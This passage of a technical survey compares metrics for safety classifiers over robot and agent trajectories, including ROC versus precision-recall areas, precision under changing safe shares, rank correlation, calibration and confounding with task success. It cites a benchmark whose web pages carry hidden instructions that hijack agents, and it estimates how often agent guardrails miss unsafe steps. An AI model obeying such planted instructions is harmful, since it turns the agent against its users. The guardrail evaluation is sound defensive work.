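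Many researchers draw a broader conclusion, that with a rare positive class the area under the precision-recall curve is the better number for comparing models. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this. Their argument starts from a way of writing both areas as averages over the safe trajectories. Pick a safe trajectory at random and set the threshold at its score $t$. Let $\text{FPR}(t)$ be the false positive rate at that threshold and $s(t)$ the share of the pool that scores above it. Then

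$$\text{ROC area}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big],\qquad \text{precision-recall area}=1-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{s(t)}\right].$$

The formulas differ mainly in the division by $s(t)$. The factor $1-\alpha$ is the same for every model tested on a given pool, so it cannot change which model scores best. Dividing by $s(t)$ makes false positives count for more when the selection is small, as it is near the top of the ranking.

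Suppose an unsafe trajectory ranks immediately above a safe one, and we swap them. The ROC area rises by 1/90,000 wherever the pair ranks, because our pool has 90,000 safe-unsafe pairs. The precision-recall area rises by 0.005 if the pair holds ranks 1 and 2. If it holds ranks 200 and 201, with 90 safe trajectories above it, the area rises by about 0.00002, which is about 220 times less.

McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that, of two such swaps, the one higher in the ranking always raises the area under the precision-recall curve more. This is slightly too strong. Suppose a ranking starts with ten unsafe trajectories, followed by eleven safe ones, an unsafe one and a safe one. Swapping the tenth and eleventh trajectories raises precision at the first safe trajectory from 1/11 to 1/10. Swapping the last two raises precision at the last safe trajectory from 12/23 to 12/22, which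 is a bigger gain. The claim does hold when precision falls steadily down the ranking, as it usually does. The exception requires a run of unsafe trajectories at the very top, which can happen with learned safety scores.

Two more scorers, D and E, rank our pool differently. D puts 50 of the 100 safe trajectories in the top 50 places and scatters the other 50 evenly through the remaining 950. E spreads all 100 safe trajectories evenly over the top 300 places.

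| | ROC area | Precision-recall area | Safe trajectories in the top 50 | Safe trajectories in the top 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.75 | 0.60 | 50 | 63 |
| E | 0.89 | 0.33 | 17 | 100 |

E has the larger ROC area and D the larger precision-recall area. Which is better depends on how many of the top-ranked trajectories will be selected. D is better for fewer than about 170, and E for more. The rarity of safe trajectories does not determine the choice, and the two areas can disagree in the same way on a balanced pool.

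McDermott and colleagues likewise recommend the ROC area when nobody yet knows how the model will be used, and also when missing a positive is the worse error, as in early screening for cancer. They recommend the precision-recall area when a false positive is the worse error and only the top-ranked examples will be used, as when a laboratory picks a few candidate molecules for expensive tests. Selecting safe training data looks much more like picking molecules, so their advice favors the precision-recall area. The reason is the harm from accepting unsafe data, so it would still apply if half the pool were safe. A monitor that must catch nearly every unsafe action, with unsafe as the positive class, is closer to the cancer case.

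When a dataset mixes groups with different shares of positives, choosing models by the precision-recall area tends to favour improvements in the group where positives are common, because that group fills the top of the ranking. A simulation with positive rates of 5% and 1% repeatedly shuffled a model's scores slightly and kept the best of 15 shuffles. Selecting by the precision-recall area lowered the ROC area within the 1% group, while selecting by the overall ROC area improved both groups. On four real datasets about people, the effect was mild, with mixed results where the groups had similar positive rates, but it grew with the gap between those rates (rank correlation 0.905). The formal proof assumes that scores in the group with the lower positive rate are perfectly calibrated and that this rate approaches zero. By analogy, if motorway trips in a driving dataset are mostly safe and city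 trips seldom are, selecting by the precision-recall area could yield a scorer that keeps improving only on motorways.

The broader claim seems to have spread largely by repetition. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make it. Of these, 167 cite no source, and 135 of the other 257 cite only papers that do not make the claim. The paper cited most often for the claim, 144 times, recommends the precision-recall *curve* for imbalanced data but does not mention preferring the area under it.

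Much of the dispute arises because the two papers address different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier ask what a reader will conclude from a plot. Their case is strong, because a developer about to train on a selection needs to know how much of it is unsafe. McDermott and colleagues ask which of two models will score higher on a single metric. They grant that ROC areas can look misleadingly high, but reply that this does no harm in a comparison if it happens for both models. The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves also both average over thresholds that nobody intends to use. If the size of the selection is known in advance, precision at that size is more useful than either area.

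### Precision when the safe share changes

The formula that links precision to the safe share is easier to use when written as the odds that a selected trajectory is safe:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false positive rate}}.$$

Selecting with a classifier multiplies the pool's odds of safe to unsafe by a fixed factor, which is the classifier's recall divided by its false positive rate. For A the factor is 0.70/0.033, or about 21. The odds in the original pool are 1:9, so the odds in A's selection are 21:9, which gives a precision of 0.70. If only 1% of the pool were safe, A would raise the odds from 1:99 to 21:99, and its precision would be 0.175. C's factor is about 7, so its precision on that pool would be 0.07.

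| Safe share | Accuracy of rejecting everything | A's accuracy | A's balanced accuracy | A's Matthews coefficient | A's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.175 |

As safe trajectories become rarer, A's accuracy rises even though its selection gets worse. Balanced accuracy stays the same. The Matthews coefficient barely changes between the first two rows and then halves.

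By the same formula, when 1% of the pool is safe, a classifier with a recall of 0.70 can reach a precision of 0.90 only if it accepts no more than about one in 1,270 unsafe trajectories, whereas classifier A accepts one in 30.

All this assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the mixture changes. They should if the new pool contains the same kinds of safe and unsafe behaviour in different proportions. If most of its unsafe trajectories are just over the budget, the false positive rate will probably be higher.

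The same arithmetic applies to guardrails for language-model agents, whose test sets often contain far more unsafe behaviour than ordinary use does. On ATBench, where about half the logs are safe, GPT-5.4's precision for safe logs is 82.6%. With the same error rates, its precision would be 34% if a tenth of the logs were safe and 98% if nine-tenths were.

Some papers omit the numbers needed for this conversion. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before each action, a language model predicts the action's immediate effects and its later effects on the task, then compares these predictions with written safety rules. The aim is to catch actions that look harmless at the time, such as changing the system's version of Python to get one project running, which can break other programs that depend on the old version.

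The SafePred paper compares its guardrail with three existing ones on recorded runs from WASP, a benchmark in which web pages contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. Each guardrail labels every step as safe or unsafe, and the paper reports accuracy and the false positive rate. Unsafe is the positive class, so a false positive is a safe step that the guardrail flags. The comparison omits the fraction of unsafe steps that each guardrail missed, which is the most important number for safety.

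We can partly recover it. If a fraction $u$ of the steps is unsafe, then

$$1-\text{accuracy}=(1-u)\cdot\text{false positive rate}+u\cdot\text{fraction missed}.$$

A guardrail can't miss more unsafe steps than there are, so GuardAgent's figures imply that at least 16% of the steps were unsafe. The last two columns below give the fraction of unsafe steps missed if $u$ was 16% and if it was 50%.

| Guardrail | Accuracy | Safe steps flagged | Unsafe steps missed if 16% are unsafe | Unsafe steps missed if 50% are unsafe |
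|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 78.9% | 6.2% | 99% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.4% | 2.5% | 53% | 19% |
| HarmonyGuard | 89.5% | 5.2% | 38% | 16% |
| SafePred | 90.6% | 4.5% | 35% | 14% |

A guardrail with 78.9% accuracy could thus catch about two thirds of the unsafe steps or almost none of them. In the second case, passing every step as safe would have scored 84%. The ranking of the guardrails is more certain, since SafePred misses the fewest unsafe steps of the four whatever the value of $u$. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and HarmonyGuard have nearly equal accuracy, but gpt-oss-safeguard-20b raises fewer false alarms and HarmonyGuard misses fewer unsafe steps.

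SafePred's accuracy of 90.6% doesn't measure how many of its alarms would be genuine in deployment, where most steps are likely to be harmless. If one step in a hundred were unsafe and SafePred kept its error rates, only 13% to 16% of its alarms would be genuine, depending on $u$. If one step in a thousand were unsafe, at most 2% would be.

### When most of the pool is safe

When almost all trajectories are unsafe, a classifier can reject every one and still have high accuracy. Precision for the safe class has the same problem when almost all trajectories are safe. Accepting every trajectory gives a precision equal to the fraction that are safe, so a useful classifier needs a higher precision than that.

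Rates of safe behaviour also need to be compared with the rate without a guardrail. Chen and colleagues also measured how often an agent complied with the safety rules over a whole task. On WASP, the agent complied in 54.8% of tasks with no guardrail and in 92.9% with HarmonyGuard. On a set of desktop tasks with delayed risks, such as leaving a password in a script, it complied in 93.2% of tasks both with and without HarmonyGuard. The agent's compliance with HarmonyGuard was nearly the same on both sets of tasks, but this was an improvement of 38.1 percentage points on WASP and no improvement on the desktop tasks.

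*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to check a classifier in this way. Its method, FOCAL, trains a policy and a *hazard critic* from recorded data. The critic is a network that estimates the worst violation that will follow if the robot takes a given action. At each step the policy proposes 16 actions. The robot takes the one with the highest expected reward among those the critic classifies as safe, or the least hazardous one if the critic classifies none as safe.

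They then compared the critic's verdict on each action taken with what happened afterwards. A step counts as safe if no violation occurs from then until the end of the episode. This label is strict, because a single violation on the last step makes every step of the episode count as unsafe, and a later mistake by the policy can count against a correct verdict. Violations occurred on three of the five tasks they checked. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others with the formulas above.

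| Task | Steps | Unsafe steps accepted | Safe steps rejected | Precision | Precision of accepting every step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 4,000 | 25.7% | 32.4% | 0.944 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CarCircle | 6,000 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 0.970 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| AntCircle | 9,333 | 22.1% | 31.2% | 0.897 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

On DroneRun, the critic had a precision of 0.944 even though it accepted a quarter of the unsafe steps. Accepting every step would have given 0.87, because only about 13% of steps were unsafe. The critic was still useful, since only about 6% of the steps it accepted were unsafe. The unsafe fraction fell from 16% to 3% on CarCircle and from 26% to 10% on AntCircle.

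Here accuracy underrates the critic. Accepting every step has an accuracy equal to the share of steps that are safe, which is higher than the critic's accuracy on all three tasks, by 18 points on DroneRun. The critic scores lower because it rejects many safe steps, and most steps are safe. Its precision looks even weaker with unsafe as the positive class. Only 26% of the steps it rejected on DroneRun were followed by a violation, compared with 44% on CarCircle and 47% on AntCircle. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a rejection disrupts the robot. In FOCAL, a step counts as rejected when the critic rejects all 16 proposals and the robot takes the least hazardous one, which may slow it down but does not stop it.

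On the other two tasks, AntVelocity and SwimmerVelocity, the robots committed no violations in 20,000 steps each. Keswani and colleagues report a precision of 1.000 for both and leave the false positive rate undefined. Any classifier that accepted at least one step would have had the same precision, even if it accepted steps at random. These two tasks can only measure how often the critic rejected safe steps, which was 9.2% of the time on AntVelocity and 20.3% on SwimmerVelocity.

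## What does correlation with true cost add?

Recall, precision and accuracy compare the classifier with a binary label. With a budget of 25, a trajectory with a cost of 26 gets the same label as one with a cost of 250 and the opposite label from one with a cost of 25. Most classifiers produce a graded score, and a test against labels cannot show whether that score rates the trajectory with a cost of 250 as less safe than the one with a cost of 26. A correlation coefficient compares the score with the true cost. It needs neither a threshold nor a budget, so it can be used before anyone has decided how much cost to allow. But it requires the true cost of every test trajectory, so most of the evidence comes from simulators.

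### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Write $x_i$ for the score of trajectory $i$, $y_i$ for its true cost, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for their averages. *Pearson's coefficient* is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

It is 1 or −1 when the points lie on a straight line, and near 0 when there is no linear trend.

*Spearman's coefficient* is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks, so it depends only on the order. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between a trajectory's two ranks, then for $n$ trajectories

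$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

*Kendall's coefficient* looks at pairs. A pair is concordant if the trajectory with the higher score also has the higher cost, and discordant if it has the lower cost. *Kendallknight*, which describes software for computing the coefficient, gives a version that allows for ties:

$$\tau=\frac{c-d}{\sqrt{(c+d+e)(c+d+f)}}.$$

Here $c$ and $d$ count the concordant and discordant pairs, $e$ counts the pairs tied only on score, and $f$ counts the pairs tied only on cost. Without ties, $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a value of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order and 20% are in the wrong order, as *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* explains.

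The sign of the correlation depends on whether a higher score means more or less safety. Haroon and Fleming's score rises with safety, so a good result is a strongly negative correlation. Its Spearman correlation with true cost ranges from −0.55 to −0.93 over fifteen tasks.

Pearson's coefficient suits a model meant to predict the cost itself, up to a change of units. It suits a safety score less well, because costs are often very skewed. Suppose four trajectories cost 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the classifier gives them risk scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The order is perfect, so Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both 1, but Pearson's is 0.82. Extreme values can also push Pearson's coefficient up. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* starts from 100 observations of two unrelated variables and adds one outlier. Moving the outlier further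 out raises Pearson's coefficient but does not change Spearman's. Many outliers inflate both coefficients.

Spearman's rank coefficient penalizes a trajectory placed far from its correct rank more heavily than Kendall's, which counts every misordered pair equally. Kendall's is more practical when no cost function exists, because it requires only a person's judgments of which of two trajectories is safer.

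Ties in true cost lower the highest value that both coefficients can reach. If most drives in a pool have no violations, most true costs are exactly zero, but a graded score still puts those drives in some order. Even a scorer that never ranks a costlier drive as safer therefore falls short of 1. In a large pool where a fraction $p$ of the costs are zero and the rest all differ, the highest possible values are $\sqrt{1-p^3}$ for Spearman's coefficient and $\sqrt{1-p^2}$ for Kendall's. With half the costs at zero, these are 0.94 and 0.87. With nine-tenths at zero, they are 0.52 and 0.44, so a Spearman coefficient of 0.5 on such a pool would be close to the maximum.

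*Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (2025) likewise concludes that when both variables have many zeros, nobody can judge the strength of an association without knowing the range of values the data allow it to take. *Kendall's tau estimator for bivariate zero-inflated count data* (2022) and *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) derive that range for counts, the usual form of violation data.

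### Two links to the earlier measures

The area under the ROC curve equals the chance that a random safe trajectory outranks a random unsafe one. To see why, we can draw the curve one trajectory at a time, starting from the safest score. Each safe trajectory moves the curve up, and each unsafe one moves it right by $1/U$, where $U$ is the number of unsafe trajectories. The height of the strip under each rightward step is the share of safe trajectories that outrank that unsafe one. Adding up the areas of the strips therefore gives the share of safe-unsafe pairs in the right order, with ties counting as half. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) points out that one can therefore estimate the area without drawing the curve, by picking such pairs at random and checking which trajectory scores higher.

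This makes the ROC area a close relative of Kendall's coefficient. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) states the relation through *Somers' D*, which is concordant minus discordant pairs, divided by the number of pairs whose true outcomes differ. For a safe-or-unsafe outcome,

$$D=2\times\text{ROC area}-1.$$

With safe/unsafe labels, $D$ counts only pairs on opposite sides of the budget. It doesn't matter whether the score orders the costs of 26 and 250 correctly, because both are unsafe. With true costs instead of labels, $D$ counts every pair with different costs, and a perfect scorer reaches 1 no matter how many of the costs are zero.

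Spearman's coefficient is similarly related to the ROC area. If no two costs are equal, the coefficient is a weighted average of $2\times\text{ROC area}-1$ over every possible position of the budget among the costs. A budget that makes $k$ of the $n$ trajectories safe gets a weight of $k(n-k)$, so budgets that split the pool near the middle count most.

The Matthews coefficient is Pearson's correlation coefficient for two columns of zeros and ones, as *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* shows. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* adds that Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients have the same value for such columns. Ranking a column of zeros and ones only relabels its two values, so Spearman's must equal Pearson's. For Kendall's, we can count pairs of trajectories for classifier A, which accepted 70 safe and 30 unsafe trajectories and rejected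 30 safe and 870 unsafe ones. There are 70 × 870 = 60,900 concordant pairs and 30 × 30 = 900 discordant ones. The labels differ in 90,000 pairs, and so do the verdicts, so $\tau$ is (60,900 − 900)/90,000, or 0.67, the same as A's Matthews coefficient.

### A high correlation with a bad selection

Suppose ten trajectories are numbered by true cost from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest), and only 1 and 2 are within budget. Scorers G and H rank them as follows, and a developer keeps the top two.

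| | Predicted order, safest first | Spearman | Kendall | ROC area | Precision in top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3, 4, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0 |
| H | 2, 1, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 | −0.03 | −0.29 | 1.00 | 1 |

G puts only 4 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, but in all four it ranks an unsafe trajectory above a safe one. H gets 29 pairs wrong, all of them between two safe trajectories or two unsafe ones. The developer's budget, which makes two of the ten trajectories safe, has a weight of 16 out of 165, or about a tenth, in the weighted average that gives Spearman's coefficient.

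The correlation still shows something that precision misses. Suppose the trajectories cost 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and the budget is 25. G's mistakes are mild, with costs of 30 and 40. If the developer later raises the budget to 45 and keeps four trajectories, G selects the four safe ones, with an average cost of 25. H selects the two safest and the two most dangerous, with an average cost of 55. A scorer with a high correlation is likely to still work well if the budget changes, which can't be inferred from precision at one threshold.

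A scorer trained on graded costs does not necessarily select better than one trained on labels. Haroon and Fleming trained two filters on the same 200 trajectories, one on the numeric costs and the other on whether each episode was over budget. The filter trained on numeric costs had a higher share of unsafe trajectories in its selection on eleven of fifteen tasks, and the share was 2.4 percentage points higher on average across all fifteen. One possible reason is that a network fitted to costs is partly trained to distinguish 150 from 250, which does not help it find a boundary at 25. The difference is small, and Haroon and Fleming regard the two kinds of supervision as about equally good.

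Differences between groups can also inflate a correlation. Suppose half of a driving dataset consists of low-cost motorway trips and half of high-cost city trips, with no overlap in cost. A score that ranks every city trip above every motorway trip, but orders trips randomly within each group, will have a Spearman coefficient of about 0.75, although it cannot distinguish a safe motorway trip from a dangerous one.

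*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) uses two checks for this problem. It tests whether a model's error on recorded data predicts how often a robot arm succeeds, not how safe it is. Models trained on more episodes may do better on both measures, which would by itself produce a correlation. The first check simulates success 5,000 times, assuming that only the number of training episodes matters, and compares the observed coefficient with the simulated ones. The second subtracts each group's average from both variables and recomputes the coefficient. In the driving example, this would lower the coefficient from 0.75 to about 0.

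### Where the scores are reliable

The same network can score whole trajectories reliably but single steps unreliably. Haroon and Fleming's comparisons of 30-step clips constrain only the sums of the scores in each clip. If two states always appear in the same clips, raising one's score by 5 and lowering the other's by 5 changes no sum, so training cannot correct the error. The 1,000 pairs for each task also cover only 1.4% to 4.2% of the states in the pool, so the network has to generalise to the rest.

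The network's held-out pair accuracy of 0.798 to 1.000 corresponds to a Kendall's coefficient of 0.60 to 1.00, but those pairs were chosen to be easy. The correlations of −0.55 to −0.93 are better trajectory-level evidence because they cover the whole pool and compare the score with the cost of full episodes.

For single steps, Haroon and Fleming trained the network from different random seeds and compared how the resulting networks ranked 5,000 steps by improvement in the score. Across nine tasks and all pairs of seeds, the rank correlation between two networks was 0.79 to 0.99. The overlap between their top 1% of steps, meaning the number of steps on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.39 to 0.92. Each network's top 1% is 50 steps, so two networks shared between about 28 and 48 of them. As with G, a high correlation over the whole list can hide disagreement at the top.

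These figures are not directly comparable, because pair accuracy measures agreement with the truth, while overlap measures agreement between two networks, which might both be wrong. Networks trained on the exact cost of every step, instead of on comparisons, agreed even less from seed to seed, with average rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.82 per task and average overlaps of 0.31 to 0.67. Haroon and Fleming conclude that scores for single steps are unreliable under either kind of supervision, at least with this amount of data.

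They also looked at what the step scores respond to. On all nine tasks, the average score fell by two to four standard deviations in total as a violation approached, though not at every stage. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, they compared each state's score with the robot's distance from the nearest hazard. The rank correlations on three layouts were 0.43, 0.44 and 0.20. When they set the robot's velocity to zero in the same states, the correlations fell to 0.09, 0.27 and 0.15, so the score reflects motion as well as position. This is sensible because a robot racing towards a hazard is in more danger than one standing beside it, so a low correlation with distance is not in itself a fault.

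Averaging explains much of the difference between the two levels. If the errors at each step were independent, averaging over 1,000 steps would shrink them about 32-fold. Errors at neighbouring steps are probably similar, so the actual reduction is smaller. Still, in an unsafe episode that Haroon and Fleming plot, the step scores fluctuate while their moving average stays fairly steady.

They tested how much averaging matters by scoring each trajectory by the mean, minimum and tenth percentile of its step scores. For each scoring method, they selected the same share of the pool and cloned a policy.

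| How the trajectory is scored | Tasks within budget, of nine | Cost on HalfCheetah (budget 20) | Cost on Hopper (budget 20) | Cost on Swimmer (budget 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 1 | 33 | 15 |
| Tenth percentile | 8 | 9 | 20 | 32 |
| Lowest step | 4 | 454 | 126 | 40 |

On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, choosing trajectories by their lowest step score was much worse than not choosing, since a clone of the whole pool had a cost of 106. Haroon and Fleming attribute this to unreliable extremes in the step scores, because the lowest of a thousand scores is often the largest error. But the test doesn't rule out another explanation. Cost is a sum over steps and the budgets here are 20 or 25, so the worst step would be a poor guide to the total even if every step score were exact. The tenth percentile does about as well as the mean, which suggests that a trajectory score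 can give extra weight to bad stretches as long as it doesn't depend on a single step.

### Predicted cost against true cost

To check OSIL's learned cost model, Burnwal and colleagues plot the predicted total cost of each trajectory in the pool against its true total cost on six simulated tasks, but they give no correlation coefficient. They judge that the model recovers the true cost on three tasks (Walker2d, Ant and Point-Circle2) and partially recovers it on the other three (Swimmer, Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1).

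"Recovers" can mean at most that the learned totals are in the same order as the violation counts, or on a straight line with them, because the scale of a learned cost depends on training. Reporting both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients would have shown which. If Spearman's is high and Pearson's is lower, the order is right but the relationship is not linear, which does no harm to selection by rank. If both are low, the order itself is poor. A coefficient would also have shown how much worse the match is where the cost is only "partially" recovered, and let others compare OSIL's cost model with their own scores on the same tasks.

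The plots have the advantage of showing where the errors lie, and errors near the budget matter most. A coefficient computed only on trajectories near the budget would quantify the errors there. It would usually be lower than the coefficient for the whole pool, since trajectories with similar costs are harder to order.

The difference between tasks may come partly from the training data. On Walker2d and Ant, the known unsafe trajectories had about four to five times the average cost of the trajectories in the pool, compared with 1.4 times on Swimmer. But the ratio is about two on all three navigation tasks, and the model did well on only one of them, so the ratio cannot fully explain the difference. How closely the learned cost matches the true cost in the plots also only loosely predicts how well the final policy performs. On Swimmer, where the model only partly recovered the true cost,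 OSIL did nearly as well with the learned cost as with the true one, while on Point-Circle2 the true cost worked better.

### Calibration

A score can rank trajectories well even if its values are misleading as probabilities. A predicted probability of safety is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the cases given a prediction of 80% turn out to be safe. Rank correlation doesn't measure calibration. Halving a set of calibrated predictions makes them all too low, but it leaves their order unchanged, so Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients and the ROC area stay the same. Calibrated predictions can also fail to rank trajectories at all. In a pool that is 10% safe, a model that predicts 10% for every trajectory is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

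Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, study calibration for robots that steer by camera. From the most recent images, their models predict the probability that the robot will be safe a given number of frames later. They use two measures. For *expected calibration error*, they sort the predictions into bins and take the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of cases that were truly safe. With $n_j$ of the $n$ predictions in bin $j$,

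$$\text{ECE}=\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\big|\text{share safe}_j-\text{average prediction}_j\big| .$$

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the prediction $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac1n\sum_i(\hat p_i-z_i)^2 .$$

Suppose a model predicts a 0.9 probability of safety for 400 cases, of which 300 are safe, and 0.2 for 600 cases, of which 150 are safe. The predictions differ from the actual safe rates by 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.09. The Brier score is 0.198. If we change the two predictions to 0.75 and 0.25, the calibration error falls to 0, but the Brier score only falls to 0.188. The remaining 0.188 is there because the model separates safe cases from unsafe ones imperfectly, and the Brier score measures this as well as calibration. Expected calibration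 error measures only calibration, but it depends on the choice of bins, and errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel out.

One of their tests uses a simulated racing car that counts as safe while it is on the track. These are the results for a network that goes straight from images to a prediction, with safe as the positive class:

| Frames ahead | F1 | Unsafe cases predicted safe | Calibration error before correction | Calibration error after |
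|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.88 | 27% | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| 120 | 0.80 | 39% | 0.135 | 0.009 |
| 180 | 0.74 | 54% | 0.139 | 0.009 |

The network gets much worse at telling safe cases from unsafe ones as it predicts further ahead, and at 180 frames it labels more than half of the unsafe cases safe. But its corrected probabilities are almost as well calibrated as at 60 frames. Mao and colleagues conclude that for such uncertain systems it makes more sense to predict a probability than a safe-or-unsafe label. This is reasonable for a monitor that can slow the car down when the probability is intermediate. It helps less with selecting training data, where someone must still accept or reject each trajectory.

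*Isotonic regression* was the correction that worked best for the racing car. It uses labelled examples to fit a step function that converts scores into probabilities and never falls as the score rises. It can give two cases the same probability but can never reverse their order, so the ranking stays essentially the same. Correction was less successful on a small physical car, where it reduced the calibration error of the same type of network from 0.280 to 0.075 for predictions 90 frames ahead.

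If a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, accepting only trajectories with a predicted probability of safety of at least 0.9 should give a precision of 0.9 or more. The precision of a cutoff on a raw score, such as the $\hat b$ of Burnwal and colleagues, is unknown until someone checks it against labels. Calibration holds only while the share of safe trajectories stays the same. Suppose a prediction of 0.8 is calibrated in a pool that is half safe, so that the odds of safety are 4 to 1. In a pool that is one-tenth safe, with the same kinds of safe and unsafe behaviour, the odds for the same score are 4 to 9, and only 31% of these trajectories would be safe.

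## Is the classifier measuring safety or task success?

If the safe trajectories in a pool also differ from the unsafe ones in some other way, a classifier may learn that difference instead of safety and still have good recall, precision and correlation with cost. The most likely such difference is task success, because success and safety are often linked.

### Four combinations

A trajectory can be safe or unsafe, and it can succeed or fail at its task, which gives four combinations. For example, a car may or may not reach a station by nine o'clock, and in either case it may or may not speed or hit something.

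| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Keeps to the limits and arrives at 8:50 | Hesitates at every junction and arrives at 9:30 |
| Unsafe | Drives at twice the limit and arrives at 8:40 | Skids off the road on the way |

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for robots that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, sorts every episode into these four groups. It also has a summary score, which counts only safe successes and discounts each one by its cost. A robot that stands still and one that crashes both score zero, which is a good reason to report all four groups.

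Whether success goes with safety depends on the domain. On tasks with a speed limit, the fastest runs earn the most reward but break the limit, so success is correlated with danger. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), by contrast, which tests the same kind of robot, failed runs break safety rules far more often than successful ones. A classifier that recognised only success would therefore look like a safety classifier for these robots, while one that recognised only failure would look like a safety classifier on a task with a speed limit.

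Suppose a pool of 1,000 drives contains these numbers:

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 20 | 80 |
| Unsafe | 880 | 20 |

A classifier that accepts all the failed drives and no others selects 100, of which 80 are safe. Its recall and precision are both 0.80 and its accuracy is 0.96, all higher than classifier A's. It does not use speed or collisions, even though it looks cautious. It also misses all 20 drives that were both safe and successful, which are the most useful to learn from, so a policy cloned from its selection would mostly learn behavior that fails the task.

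Measuring accuracy separately on successful and failed drives exposes the problem. This classifier rejects every successful drive and accepts every failed one, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 in both groups, no better than chance. The check needs a success label for each test trajectory, which is usually easy to get, and enough examples of the rarest combination of safety and success. Evaluators can also remove the link between safety and success from the test data, as Burnwal and colleagues did when they tested SafeMIL on safe and unsafe runs that were both drawn from high-return recordings.

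### Classifiers trained on success

Some filters for robot data are meant to identify task success. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Demo-SCORE, which starts from human demonstrations of a task such as putting a spoon in a rack. All the demonstrations succeed, but some use strategies the robot cannot copy reliably, such as gripping the spoon by the edge of its head.

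Demo-SCORE first trains a policy on all the demonstrations and runs it at several points during training, recording whether each run succeeds. Fewer than 100 runs can be enough. For each point except the last, it trains a small network to predict from the robot's state at a single moment whether the run succeeded. It then uses the runs from the last point to choose the best network. That network scores every state in every demonstration, and Demo-SCORE keeps a demonstration if its average score is above the average for the runs that trained the network. A policy trained on the remaining demonstrations succeeded 15 to 35 percentage points more often than one trained on all of them.

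Demo-SCORE closely resembles the safety filter of Haroon and Fleming. The main difference is that Demo-SCORE uses no safety labels, so whether it would also remove dangerous demonstrations depends on whether danger makes the robot fail. It would probably reject a grip that drops the spoon, but its labels provide no basis for rejecting a fast swing past somebody's face that always gets the spoon into the rack.

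Safety labels do not fully prevent a classifier from confusing safety with task success. Seo and colleagues train on demonstrations from a cautious expert who may do the task poorly, and a classifier that learns to recognise this expert may partly learn to recognise poor performance. They note that earlier methods, which keep the new policy's behaviour close to the cautious expert's, also copy the expert's inefficiency. Their method uses the cautious demonstrations only to mark which actions are allowed in each state, and imitates a skilled expert within those limits. This avoids copying the cautious expert's slowness, but a fast, harmless manoeuvre that the cautious expert never made is still forbidden.

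### Score, cost and return on fifteen tasks

Haroon and Fleming report how their score correlates with both return and cost. The first three columns below are their rank correlations, and we can calculate the last from those three. The first five tasks limit the speed of a walking, hopping or swimming robot. In the other ten, a robot called Point or Car drives to goals, presses buttons or drives in circles.

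| Task | Score and cost | Score and return | Cost and return | Score and cost, return held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −0.90 | −0.31 | +0.35 | −0.89 |
| Walker2d | −0.83 | +0.22 | +0.11 | −0.88 |
| Ant | −0.89 | −0.34 | +0.50 | −0.88 |
| Hopper | −0.72 | +0.20 | +0.29 | −0.83 |
| Swimmer | −0.90 | −0.36 | +0.35 | −0.89 |
| CarGoal1 | −0.65 | −0.65 | +0.31 | −0.62 |
| CarGoal2 | −0.67 | −0.56 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
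| PointGoal1 | −0.66 | −0.79 | +0.40 | −0.61 |
| PointGoal2 | −0.75 | −0.59 | +0.36 | −0.71 |
| PointButton1 | −0.55 | −0.44 | +0.31 | −0.48 |
| PointButton2 | −0.61 | −0.47 | +0.28 | −0.56 |
| CarButton1 | −0.63 | −0.44 | +0.27 | −0.59 |
| CarButton2 | −0.64 | −0.53 | +0.44 | −0.53 |
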